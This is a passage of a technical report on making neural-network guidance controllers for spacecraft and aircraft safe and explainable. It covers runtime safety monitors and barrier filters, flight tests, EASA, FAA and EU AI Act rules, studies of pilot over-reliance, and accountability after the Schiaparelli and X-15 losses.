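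The network met the speed limit in 98% of cases. This figure may be pessimistic because Origer and colleagues assumed that the velocities follow a bell curve, which has no upper limit. The average speed at 1 km was about 10.5 m/s. If velocity changed roughly in proportion to mass, the published spread would imply a highest speed of about 13.9 m/s, and the network would always meet the limit.

The polynomial is reliable only near the planned flight. Origer and colleagues estimate how far it can be trusted, but their estimate is approximate and applies to one variable at a time. They also ran 10,000 simulations for each variable, and the network always handled larger deviations than the polynomial could cover.

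*High-order expansion of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations flows* (2025) applies the same approach to comet 67P. It reports that, with the starting position uncertain by 25 m and the mass by 0.1 kg, a G&CNet reached an altitude of 250 m at less than 0.23 m/s in 99.76% of cases, so about one in 400 would still exceed that speed.

These certificates cover errors in the starting state, but a landing can fail for other reasons. Such a certificate would not have revealed that Holt and colleagues' imitation network for 67P could not handle navigation errors.

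The Psyche study also shows how easily engineers can leave something out of a requirement. Origer and colleagues had to include the speed limit in their simulation tests because a spacecraft that the network can no longer control still reaches an altitude of 1 km before it hits the asteroid. If the requirement had covered only altitude, the tests would have counted such a crash as a success.

### Overruling the network in flight

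In runtime assurance, a separate, simpler monitor checks each of the network's commands during the flight and blocks, alters or replaces the unsafe ones, so engineers don't have to predict everything the network will do. With switching, the monitor gives control to a backup, as Astrobee's software did during the first docking attempt. With filtering, it changes the network's command only as much as safety requires.

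Suppose a spacecraft is d metres from a docking port, closing at v metres per second, and can brake at a = 0.1 m/s². It needs v²/2a metres to stop, so it can avoid a collision only if

v ≤ √(2ad)

At 50 m the speed cap is √(2 × 0.1 × 50) = 3.16 m/s. A switching monitor could trigger full braking when the spacecraft reaches this cap. If it checks only once a second, it must act earlier, because the spacecraft may move closer and speed up between checks. If the engine can also accelerate the spacecraft at 0.1 m/s², the cap at 50 m falls to 2.97 m/s.

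A filter can intervene more gradually. Engineers define a safety function h that is positive in safe states and zero at the limit, here h = 2ad − v². The control barrier condition is

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive number that the engineers choose. The condition lets h shrink, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero, so h never becomes negative. If u is the commanded braking, then dh/dt = 2v(u − a), and the condition becomes

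u ≥ a − αh/(2v)

The table shows what happens at 50 m, with α = 0.1 per second, if the network wrongly commands an acceleration of 0.1 m/s² towards the port. A negative minimum means some acceleration is still safe.

| Closing speed | h | Minimum braking | Command after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 9 | −0.35 m/s² | Accelerate at 0.1 m/s², unchanged |
| 2 m/s | 6 | −0.05 m/s² | Accelerate at 0.05 m/s² |
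| 3 m/s | 1 | 0.083 m/s² | Brake at 0.083 m/s² |
| 3.16 m/s | 0 | 0.1 m/s² | Brake at 0.1 m/s² |

When there are several limits, the computer looks for the command closest to the network's that satisfies all of them. An engineer can check every line of this calculation without knowing anything about the network's weights. In that sense, runtime assurance still requires interpretability, but in the monitor rather than the controller.

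The guarantee depends on the monitor's model being correct. If a worn thruster can brake at only 0.08 m/s², a spacecraft that starts braking at the 3.16 m/s cap hits the port at 1.4 m/s. The guarantee also depends on accurate measurements. If the monitor uses the same position estimate as the network, it may fail to detect an error in that estimate, or may intervene when nothing is wrong.

### InnoCube's safety cage

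InnoCube carried a simple switching monitor, which Djebko and colleagues call a safety cage. They first listed the ways a faulty controller could endanger the satellite. The main danger was a spin faster than 20° per second, which could strain the flexible antennas, disrupt communication and reduce solar power. They therefore limited the wheels' torque, the wheels' speed and the duration of each experiment. A separate software module compared the telemetry with these limits.

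The limit on wheel speed is a simple rule that can constrain a network nobody understands, because a satellite can turn only as fast as the momentum of its wheels allows. If everything starts at rest, a wheel at its limit of 1,500 revolutions per minute can turn InnoCube about the x-axis at no more than 12° per second. The satellite turns more easily about the z-axis, where even the lower limit of 700 revolutions per minute would allow 24° per second, so the monitor also had to check the turn rate.

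If the satellite exceeded a limit, the software would switch off the active controller and send no further commands to the wheels or the magnetic actuators. The satellite could then drift safely, because the solar panels on all its long sides generate power even while it tumbles. Operators would have time to find the fault and reset the system.

The safety cage never intervened in the experiments. This is good evidence that the network respected the limits, but it does not show how well the cage would have handled a real failure in orbit. Djebko and colleagues want to add formal verification to the cage.

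### A watchdog for a pointing network

Hobbs and colleagues followed a neural controller from its first simulations to orbit. The controller flew on a 6U CubeSat, a satellite about twice the size of InnoCube, and had to point a sensor in a given direction while keeping it at least 45° away from the Sun. The network chose the satellite's orientations, and a conventional controller drove the reaction wheels to reach them.

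The team trained the network by reinforcement learning with a textbook model of the satellite, and searched that model for conditions in which the network failed. They then used a more detailed simulator, and after that ran the network on the flight processor, connected to the simulator. Later they added real reaction wheels and a copy of the satellite's attitude control board. Before the flight they ran thousands of basic simulations, ten tests with the processor and eight with the added hardware.

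The processor tests exposed an error in the calculation of the commanded orientations and showed that the network gave new commands too often for the satellite to settle between them. Both problems lay in how the network worked with the rest of the system, so a proof about the network alone could have missed them. But ten and eight tests are too few for a statistical claim. Even if all eight hardware tests had succeeded, they would have ruled out only failure rates above 31%.

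In orbit, the satellite behaved much as it had in the ground tests, with its orientation typically differing by less than 5°. The largest differences came after big turns, while the satellite was settling. The team made this comparison after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting conditions, which nobody could have known exactly beforehand. The comparison shows that the simulators were realistic, but not that they could have predicted this flight.

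The team also tested BetterNet, a statistical monitor that uses the activity inside the network to estimate whether the network will meet its requirements. They fitted it to simulated flights and applied it to the data from orbit. Its estimate began to fall at about 900 s. At about 1,250 s, the sensor was more than 30° from its target and no longer met the pointing requirement. Operators could have had almost six minutes' warning without anyone knowing what the individual neurons do.

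The Sun had moved close to the target direction, and the network, which had not malfunctioned, turned the sensor away to protect it. If the Sun is within 15° of the target, no controller can keep the sensor pointed within 30° of the target and 45° from the Sun. An engineer who knows the orbit can calculate in advance when this will happen, and the calculation would also show why. The watchdog would be more valuable for failures that nobody can calculate, but one predicted decline in one flight doesn't show how reliably it detects those or how often it raises false alarms.

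Hobbs and colleagues leave the performance of their safety guardrails, which would overrule the network, to a later paper. They explain that having a network output orientations instead of torques limits the choice of guardrails. Engineers can then restrict the requested orientations or switch to a backup, but they can't adjust each torque, so the guardrails may have to intervene more often than necessary.

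### When the craft cannot stop

A tumbling CubeSat can safely idle, but the docking spacecraft can't. If its monitor switched everything off when it was 50 m from the port and closing at 3 m/s, it would hit the port 17 s later. It needs a backup that brakes the spacecraft, which can then idle safely.

A lander in its final burn has even less room. Suppose it is falling towards the Moon at 10 m/s with an engine that can accelerate it upwards at 5 m/s². The Moon's gravity cancels 1.62 m/s² of that, so the lander needs 14.8 m to stop at full thrust. If it saves propellant by waiting until that height to brake, switching off the engine would make it hit the ground at 12 m/s after 1.3 s. Only full thrust is safe, so a filter would have to make every decision in place of the network.

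Engineers could add a backup controller that can complete the landing. If it took one second to take over, with the engine off for that second, it would need to do so at least 31 m above the ground. The lander would have to slow down higher up and descend for longer. Each extra second uses the propellant for another 1.62 m/s of braking, so the backup would reduce the efficiency for which the engineers chose the network. The backup would also have to work from every state in which the network might leave the lander. If engineers trust it to do that, they have to consider how much the network still adds.

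Without a backup, the case that the network is safe depends entirely on tests and proofs done before launch. Engineers couldn't use an explanation to save the lander in 1.3 seconds either, but an explanation could help them earlier to find a fault that their tests had missed, such as an angle that jumps from −180° to +180°.

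## What crews, regulators and space agencies need to know

An engineer who studies a controller before a flight needs a different explanation from a pilot who is flying with it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, draws this distinction in its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. The paper defines explainability as the ability to tell people how a system arrives at its results, in a form they can understand, with suitable detail and in time.

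EASA divides explainability into two kinds. Development and post-operational explainability is for engineers, certification authorities, maintenance staff and accident investigators, who need detailed information about how the system works and usually have weeks to study it. Operational explainability is for pilots, air traffic controllers and others who work with the system while it runs, and who need only the information that helps with their current task. In space missions, the audience also includes mission controllers, who don't learn of a landing on Mars until minutes after it happens.

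### The developer looking for a fault

A developer needs to know what to change. EASA says developers need to find causal links between inputs and outputs, locate the model's limits, and identify the conditions in which it performs badly. They can also test explanations more directly than most other users can. The jump in angle that Bak and Tran found in the collision-avoidance networks is a useful explanation because a developer can test it by encoding the angle differently, retraining the network and simulating the same encounter again. If the collision persists, the explanation was wrong or incomplete.

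EASA asks applicants to list everyone who needs explanations, state what each group needs, and document the methods that will provide them. Its illustrative examples include saliency maps and local approximations, which suit a G&CNet poorly. Counterexamples from formal verification, or the nearest state in which the command would change, would give a developer more information.

EASA also treats explainability as secondary to what it calls learning assurance, the planned work of showing that developers have found and corrected the errors in training and that the model performs adequately on new data. It considers explainability impractical without that assurance.

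After a flight, investigators need records. EASA distinguishes three uses for these records: the operator's routine safety monitoring, the designer's checks that real conditions still match the assumed ones, and accident investigation. Storing enough data is easy for a small controller. At four bytes per number, a controller with six inputs and three outputs that runs 450 times a second produces about 16 kB per second, or 58 MB an hour. If the network has no memory, investigators can use the recorded inputs and the weights to recompute every neuron's activity at any moment, though they would still have to work out what that activity meant.

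### The certifier before the flight

A certifier has to decide whether the evidence is good enough to let the craft fly. For conventional software, developers write down requirements and trace each one to the code that fulfils it. A certifier can't trace the requirement to brake in time through a G&CNet this way, because no single weight fulfils it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) argues that existing standards, such as DO-178 for airborne software, are inadequate because of the shift from requirements to data, and therefore builds on EASA's approach.

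EASA accepts that applicants may not always be able to open the "AI black box", and expects them to reduce the remaining risk in other ways, which could include runtime assurance. It also limits what an opaque component may do. Aviation authorities grade components by the consequences of failure, with level A for catastrophic failures, such as those that could destroy the aircraft, and level B for hazardous ones. EASA will initially accept components trained on labelled examples only below level B.

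Designers can sometimes give a component a less demanding assurance level because an independent component backs it up. EASA does not allow this reduction for items inside a machine-learning constituent, so adding a monitor would not by itself qualify a network for a more critical role. The 2024 guidance also leaves reinforcement learning for a later issue, so it does not cover networks trained by trial and error, like InnoCube's. Developers could still seek approval under this guidance to use a network trained by imitation for a less critical function.

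EASA is now turning the guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, which sets general specifications for systems that assist people or work alongside them. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale that operators must be able to understand a system's limits and intervene safely. It also said the proposal initially limits how safety-critical these systems can be and bans learning in flight (Halldale, *Navigating the Runway*, which also carries the pilots' reply). Developers may retrain a network on the ground and install the new version through a documented change.

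Public comments closed in March 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, and EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to separate fields such as airworthiness and air operations. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that this proposal was due in 2026, but it had not appeared by September either. EASA (2026) has also released a draft third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation. Comments on that draft closed on 12 August 2026.

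The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. It proposes starting with low-risk uses and treating systems that have finished learning differently from those that learn in service. It is a plan for the agency's own work and does not give applicants numbered explainability objectives like EASA's. The two authorities may still converge. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* reports that the FAA took part in the group that helped EASA draft its proposal. AVweb's *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (2026) describes an agreement to align the approval of new technologies, including automated flight decks.

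SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, are jointly writing an industry process standard, ARP6983/ED-324. EASA's 2024 guidance described the work as still in progress. Such a standard is voluntary, but an authority can recognise it as an acceptable way to meet a rule.

No regulator like EASA certifies European science probes. The space agency sets requirements in its contracts, often by citing standards from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS). ECSS published a machine learning handbook in November 2024, but its handbooks offer advice rather than requirements, so a project can follow this one closely without having to prove that anyone can explain its neural network.

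| Document | Does it bind applicants? | Explanation or other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, second issue | No, but EASA can use it in a certification project | Explanation methods and monitoring, plus other measures for the remaining risk |
| NPA 2025-07 | No, it is a proposal | Assurance, human factors and ethics |
| FAA roadmap | No | Assurance built up in steps |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Only if a rule or contract calls for it | Evidence from the development process |
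| ECSS handbook | No | Advice on developing and checking models |

Certifiers thus have several documents but no settled rule on how much of a neural controller somebody must understand.

### How the EU AI Act reaches an aircraft

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Chapter III, Section 2 requires systems the Act classes as high-risk to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, and sets further requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and robustness. These requirements affect the controller of an airliner only indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the EU's main aviation regulation. Under that amendment, the European Commission must take the requirements into account when it adopts detailed aviation rules about AI safety components.

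This sentence binds the people who write the aviation rules. Manufacturers have nothing specific to comply with until those rules are written, and the transparency requirement will apply to aircraft in whatever form the rules give it. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's first step towards writing them.

A regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI has already changed the Act once. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It adds the same sentence to seven articles of the aviation regulation, beginning with those on aircrew and air operations. The commentary in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* stresses that aviation keeps its own authorities, conformity checks and enforcement. The Omnibus also postpones the Act's general high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*,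 2026). The date of EASA's second proposal matters more to an aircraft manufacturer than either of these dates.

The Act does not cover AI used only for military purposes, such as an agent for a fighter aircraft, and its lists of regulated products do not include spacecraft. It gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions about them, in areas such as employment and credit, but it does not give passengers a right to know why an autopilot turned.

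### The crew with seconds to act

What a crew needs to know depends on how much authority the system has. In its guidance, EASA sorts applications into levels and expects a different kind of operational explanation at each.

| Level | Who decides and acts | What the user needs explained |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | The person, with better information | Nothing beyond existing cockpit rules |
| 1B | The person, with help in choosing | Enough to judge a suggestion |
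| 2A | The system does agreed tasks under full oversight | What it has decided or done |
| 2B | Person and system share the work flexibly | Enough to discuss a common plan |
| 3A | The system, with a person who can step in | Enough to decide whether to override it |
| 3B | The system alone | Nothing, because it has no user |

A neural autopilot that a pilot supervises throughout would probably fall under 2A. At 3B, operational explanation is no longer needed, but nobody is left to correct a mistake, so developers and certifiers have to find problems before the flight that a pilot might otherwise have noticed. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at levels 2 or 3A before 2035, and expects those at 3B in 2050.

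EASA suggests that an explanation might include the system's goal, the conditions assumed in training, its usual way of reasoning, the circumstances it considered, the trade-offs it made and the sources of its data. A crew can learn much of this during its own training. EASA wants explanations given in flight to be shorter when time is short.

When the docking spacecraft is 50 m from the port, closing at 3 m/s and able to brake at 0.1 m/s², it needs 45 m to stop, so the crew has 1.7 s before it must brake. Reading a 20-word explanation at four words a second takes 5 s. If the crew reads it before braking, the spacecraft hits the port at 1.4 m/s. A line on a screen marking the predicted stopping point, with the port beside it, would be much more useful. It would show whether somebody needs to overrule the network, although it would not explain why the network gave its command.

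EASA's explainability objectives include providing a measure of confidence in each output and monitoring whether the inputs and performance remain within the limits for which the designers have evidence. A pilot wouldn't need to know anything about the network's reasoning to use a warning that the aircraft has left those limits.

NASA's human-rating rules, which it must apply to spacecraft that carry its crews, are the strictest requirement here. The 2017 edition, NPR 8705.2C, requires that the crew be able to manually override higher-level software and automation, unless switching to manual control would itself cause a catastrophe. That exception could apply to a lander in its final burn. The rule does not require the software to explain its decisions, but the crew still has to recognise when to override it, and a clear display helps with that more than an interpretable network would.

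Two pilots' organisations, the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA), published a joint position, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, in December 2025. It calls black-box systems "unsuitable" for use on board aircraft, in air traffic control or in maintenance if nobody can understand or trace how they reach a decision. The organisations want AI to offer the pilot options, never a fixed outcome, and to show how it selected them and how confident it is. They also want the pilot to choose an option, start any action and be able to override whatever follows.

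Their best argument is that as long as pilots remain accountable for a flight, pilots need a matching degree of understanding and authority. They also warn against simply promoting trust in a system. Pilots should trust it as much as its record and limits justify, and should learn those limits in training.

The demand for options suits a system that recommends a diversion airport, but it cannot apply to a network that sends commands to the motors 450 times a second. Conventional autopilots do not offer a choice each time they move a control surface either. The wording on black boxes is ambiguous for a G&CNet, because engineers can trace every multiplication in it and still not understand the result.

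ECA's objection to the EASA proposal concerns authority as well as opacity. It told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-makers, and cautioned against rules that might give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. EASA's level 2 allows a system to choose and carry out actions while a person watches. A controller simple enough to print on one line would meet the demand for transparency, but ECA would still find it unacceptable if it had operational authority.

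### Whether explanations help people catch errors

All these proposals assume that people will notice more of a machine's mistakes if they receive an explanation. The apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cast doubt on this, because people who could see a model's formula were no better at correcting its most obvious error, and at first were worse.

Aviation researchers studied over-reliance on automation long before deep learning. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported an experiment in which 80 students performed a simulated flying task, some of them with an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had only their instruments. When it gave wrong advice, students followed it in about 65% of cases,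 although other instruments showed that it was wrong. Over-reliance harmed their performance far more than a slightly worse display would have. The students were not trained pilots, however, and the aid did not explain its advice, so the experiment measures the over-reliance that explanations would have to prevent.

A 2016 experiment by Joseph Mercado and colleagues was more encouraging. Thirty people planned missions for a group of unmanned vehicles with the help of a software agent, which sometimes recommended the worse of two plans. They saw either the plans alone, the plans with the agent's reasons, or both of these with predicted outcomes and uncertainties. They were better at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice when they had more information, and their workload and response times did not rise measurably. But the docking crew does not have time to compare two plans, as these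 participants did.

Carl Westin, Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn studied how 16 air traffic control professionals responded to automated advice on keeping aircraft apart. Some of the advice was a disguised replay of a solution the same person had chosen earlier. The professionals accepted this advice more often than advice based on a different approach, but they sometimes rejected their own solutions. People may therefore agree more readily with a system that reasons in a familiar way, whether or not it is right. To assess safety, researchers have to count how often people reject wrong advice, because ratings of trust or satisfaction don't measure this.

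They also have to count the good commands that people overrule. Suppose a controller makes a dangerous error on 1% of occasions, and the crew catches 60% of these errors and never interferes otherwise. Dangerous errors then get through on 0.4% of occasions. Now suppose an explanation raises the catch rate to 80% but also leads the crew to overrule 0.5% of correct commands, each time with a dangerous result. The total rises to

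0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.005 = 0.007

or 0.7%. The crew catches more errors and the flight is less safe. When a machine is usually right, a small increase in unnecessary interventions can cancel a large improvement in vigilance.

Workload can have the same effect, since reading an explanation takes time away from watching the instruments. EASA expects designers to weigh the detail of an explanation against the mental effort of absorbing it.

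A convincing test would need more people than most of these studies had. Researchers need about 80 independent observations with the explanation and 80 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 80%, at the usual 5% significance threshold. They could reach that number by presenting several faults to each crew, but a crew that has just seen one fault will be looking for the next, while a real crew may meet its first serious fault after years in which the controller was always right.

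### Mission control, minutes behind

A radio signal from Mars takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Earth. A landing takes roughly seven minutes from the top of the atmosphere to the ground. When the delay is longer than the landing, the lander is already safe or destroyed by the time mission control learns that the descent has begun.

EASA's levels don't quite fit this case. Mission control watches from a distance, as at level 3A, but during a landing it has no more power to intervene than the absent user at level 3B. Before the landing, it needs to know the range of conditions in which it can safely switch the network on. If the craft survives, mission control then has to decide whether to let the network control the next manoeuvre too.

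Probes often have little capacity for sending data home. At 1,000 bits per second, one minute of the full record, with 450 entries per second, would take more than two hours to transmit. The craft could instead send its estimated state and its command once a second, which needs only about 290 bits per second. Controllers on the ground can feed each state into an identical copy of the network and compare the commands. If they differ, controllers should suspect damaged memory or a processor fault. If they match, the network ran as trained, and controllers can look for the cause of the problem in the state estimate, the craft or the training.

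The comparison works only if both copies have the same weights. A network that keeps learning in flight would have to transmit every update, and drifting memristor weights would make an exact copy impossible. EASA wrote its ban on learning in service for aircraft, but the same rule would help a team diagnose a probe from Earth.

The delay matters much less during a long cruise. Izzo and Öztürk's Earth–Venus spacecraft has so little thrust that firing in the wrong direction for half an hour changes its velocity by only 0.4 m/s. Mission control could check the network's command against the solver's and send a correction within the day.

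## Who answers when a craft, a crew or a science mission is lost

After a loss, the people who built, approved and operated the neural network controller have to explain the loss to those who paid for the craft, flew in it or lost relatives in it, because the network can't. If they can't explain the controller, they may not be able to explain the loss either.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a court, a parliament or a superior. Bovens argues that transparency alone is not enough, because it doesn't oblige anyone in particular to examine what an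 organisation publishes. If ESA published every weight of a G&CNet, it would be transparent about the network, but accountability would also require a body, such as the council of ESA's member states, that could question the people who approved the network and act on their answers.

Accountability differs from causal responsibility, blame and liability. A gust of wind can be causally responsible for a crash, but it can't be blamed. People are to blame if they did something wrong without a good excuse. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or accept a penalty, and some laws impose it on people who did nothing wrong. An engineer can be fully accountable for a decision and still avoid both blame and liability, because the body the engineer answers to may find the decision reasonable.

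### How Schiaparelli calculated that it was underground

Schiaparelli, a test lander, crashed on Mars on 19 October 2016. Its software followed rules that engineers had written and used no neural network. ESA's Inspector General, Toni Tolker-Nielsen, chaired the inquiry. Tolker-Nielsen (2017), *ExoMars 2016*, is the public version of the inquiry's findings.

The parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, and the capsule swung so fast that its gyroscopes reached the highest rate they could measure. The sensor unit then raised a flag. While the flag was up, the software calculated the capsule's orientation as if it were turning steadily at the maximum rate, when it was actually swinging back and forth. The engineers expected the flag to last 15 milliseconds, which would have added an error of only 3° even at 200° per second. It lasted much longer, and the estimated orientation was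 wrong by about 165°, as if the capsule were nearly upside down.

The radar then measured the distance to the ground correctly, and the software converted it into an altitude:

altitude = distance × cos(angle from the vertical)

The cosine of 165° is −0.97, so with the capsule 3.7 km up, the formula gives an altitude of about −3.6 km. The software detected that the radar and gyroscopes disagreed, but its designers had expected only the radar to fail. Because the craft couldn't land without the radar, they had programmed the software to use the radar data anyway after five seconds, and nothing checked whether the resulting altitude was possible.

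The software released the parachute, fired the thrusters and switched them off again after three seconds. The rule for switching them off depended on the craft's energy, which per kilogram is

gh + v²/2

where g is Mars's gravity, 3.7 m/s², h is the altitude and v is the speed. With h at −3.6 km, the first term is about −13,000 joules, and the total would have stayed negative at any speed below about 160 m/s. The craft fell for another 34 seconds and hit the ground at about 150 m/s.

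The inquiry found four root causes: the engineers had modelled the parachute's behaviour too optimistically; the flag lasted too long and the software handled it badly; the design had too few safeguards against failures; and nobody had measured the flag's duration when accepting the sensor unit from its supplier. If the flag had lasted 15 milliseconds, the landing would probably have succeeded and the other weaknesses stayed hidden.

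The inquiry was a limited form of accountability. ESA's council and Director General requested it, the project's engineers answered questions, and the board passed judgement. The board's published findings include sixteen recommendations but no penalties. The board was also less independent than a court, since five of its eleven members worked for ESA or had retired from it.

### The X-15 and the moral crumple zone

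The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew to the edge of space. One of the three built had an adaptive controller, the MH-96, which adjusted its own gains in flight as the air pressure changed. On 15 November 1967, that aircraft broke up, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) called it the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight controller.

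*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr, 2014) reconstructs the flight. Starting one minute after launch, sparks from a motor in a wingtip experiment disturbed the electrical system for almost three minutes. Adams reported that the warning lights for his computer and instruments were on. Ground control acknowledged this but kept assuring him he was in good shape while the aircraft drifted sideways. His main display showed different quantities in different modes, and he seems to have read it as if it were in the other mode. Just under four minutes after launch he reported a spin, and two seconds later ground control told him to get his experiment in and the camera on.

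The aircraft came out of the spin in an upside-down dive. The MH-96 then began to drive the control surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move, and 17 seconds later the aircraft started to break up. The MH-96 was not opaque in the way a neural network is, and people flew with it knowing that it tended to oscillate like this when its gains were close to their maximum.

According to NASA, the original accident board concluded that Adams had let the aircraft drift off its heading because he was distracted, misread a display and possibly had vertigo. It also recognised the electrical fault and the MH-96's part in the break-up. In their own investigation, Barshi and colleagues put more weight on the organisation. They blame managers for not requiring tests of the experiment's electrical equipment, and the aircraft's designers and ground control for not alerting the pilot. They found no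 evidence that disorientation had affected Adams during the climb or his experimental manoeuvres, and they think ground control could very likely have saved the flight by aborting it. They still list several mistakes by Adams, including forgetting to disengage the MH-96 when he took manual control.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, names what can happen to people in Adams's position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots climbed until the aircraft stalled. Elish argues that years of monitoring the autopilot had left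 the two junior pilots with little practice in flying by hand, but that American news coverage still focused on their errors.

A rule can create a moral crumple zone before any accident happens. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, no matter how much of the flying a computer does. In the docking example, the crew had 1.7 seconds to overrule the network. If the operator's manual made the crew responsible for catching the network's mistakes, they would take the blame for a failure they had almost no chance of preventing.

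Elish writes about public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability, and criminal cases since then have differed in whether they held the operator or the company responsible. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, while the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. In May 2026, by contrast, a Paris appeals court convicted Airbus and Air France of manslaughter over the loss of flight 447 and held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). The presiding judge said the lower court, which had acquitted them in 2023, had ignored the chain of causes within which the pilots acted. Each company received the maximum fine of €225,000, and both told reporters they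 would appeal (Associated Press' *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026)).

The 2023 acquittal also shows why liability needs its own category, because the companies were cleared of the crime but their civil liability was acknowledged (Bir, 2026, *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 plane crash*).

### Whether learning machines leave a gap

In these cases, investigators could at least identify people whose decisions had contributed to the loss. Some philosophers think this may be impossible when the machine has learned its behaviour. Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" for this problem in 2004, and Robert Sparrow made a related argument about autonomous weapons in 2007.

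1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they could foresee and control it well enough.
2. A learning machine acts on rules that nobody wrote, so neither its makers nor its users can foresee and control all its actions well enough.
3. The machine can't be responsible either, because it can't suffer a punishment or care about one.
4. Nobody is therefore responsible for some of the harm that such machines do.

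Sparrow adds the moral premise that waging war justly requires somebody to be responsible for the deaths it causes. He concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

The second premise is the weak point for a G&CNet. Its designers choose the cost function and the examples, freeze the weights before launch and can test the network in simulation as often as they like. Even if they can't foresee a particular failure, they can foresee that the network may behave badly in states its training didn't cover. They control the decision to launch it anyway and can answer for it. The premise is more plausible for a controller that continues to learn in flight, because the network that fails may not be the one anyone tested.

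Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. He points out that holding someone responsible can mean several things, including asking for their reasons, judging their character and imposing a sanction. When one of these makes no sense, another still may. If a landing network fails in a way nobody could have predicted, punishing its designers might be unfair, but people can still ask them why they chose that training data.

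Peter Königs questions whether such gaps would be a problem even if they existed. People don't usually think it's a moral scandal when nobody is to blame for an earthquake. They usually worry that a gap will leave victims uncompensated and make developers careless. Lawmakers can address both worries by making somebody pay regardless of fault. This reply meets the need for compensation better than the need for an explanation, since a compensated family may still want to know what happened, and engineers need to know before they fly again.

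Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci accept that there is a problem but divide it into four. There may be nobody to blame (a culpability gap), people may be unable to understand and explain what they did together with a machine (a moral accountability gap), public bodies may be unable to explain their decisions to citizens (a public accountability gap), and engineers may not recognise or act on their duty to prevent harm (an active responsibility gap). Opacity contributes directly to the two accountability gaps. They favour designing the whole system, including the organisation around it, so that at least one person understands what the machine can do and accepts responsibility for it. That person would need to know the network's limits but not what its weights mean.

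Their division fits Schiaparelli well. Although no learning machine was involved, culpability was hard to assign because the error passed through a supplier, a prime contractor and an agency. Opacity can make this old problem worse, but removing opacity wouldn't solve it.

### Replaying the crash with a network on board

Suppose a G&CNet had controlled Schiaparelli's thrusters. Given the same wrong orientation and the same altitude of −3.6 km, it switches the thrusters off after three seconds, and the lander crashes as before. What could investigators find out?

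Investigators could reconstruct every command by running a copy of the network on the logged inputs, provided that the weights were fixed and the copy rounded numbers in the same way as the flight processor. They could also give the copy the true orientation and altitude. If it then keeps the thrusters on, the wrong estimate caused the shutdown. They could find the orientation error at which the thrusters go off in 166 runs, by increasing the error from 0° to 165° in steps of 1° and recalculating the altitude each time.

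Much of the inquiry would also have been the same whatever had computed the commands, because the parachute model was too optimistic and nobody had measured the flag.

The general fault would be harder to identify in the network. In the real lander, investigators could see from the altitude formula that any estimated tilt of more than 90° makes the altitude negative, at every height and speed. The 166 runs would cover only this flight. They might show that the thrusters switched off at an error of 97°, but at a different height and speed the thrusters might switch off at 60°, or flicker on and off. Investigators could sample more flights, or try to verify the network over a small range of states, but they would have no rule from which to derive the answer.

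Investigators would also want to know whether the training was at fault. An optimal control solver never flies a lander underground, so the network would have had no examples with a negative altitude. The shutdown could have come from the cost function, from how the network extrapolated beyond its examples, or from its random initial weights. To tell these apart, investigators could train 20 new networks from different random initial weights. If all 20 switched the thrusters off, the cause would probably be something they shared, such as the examples. If only 9 did, chance would have played a large part. Investigators could then add examples with negative altitudes, retrain and see whether the fault disappeared.

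Such an experiment shows what this kind of training tends to produce, which is useful evidence about the developers' choices, but it doesn't explain why this particular network switched off. The experiment is possible only if the developers kept their data, software and settings.

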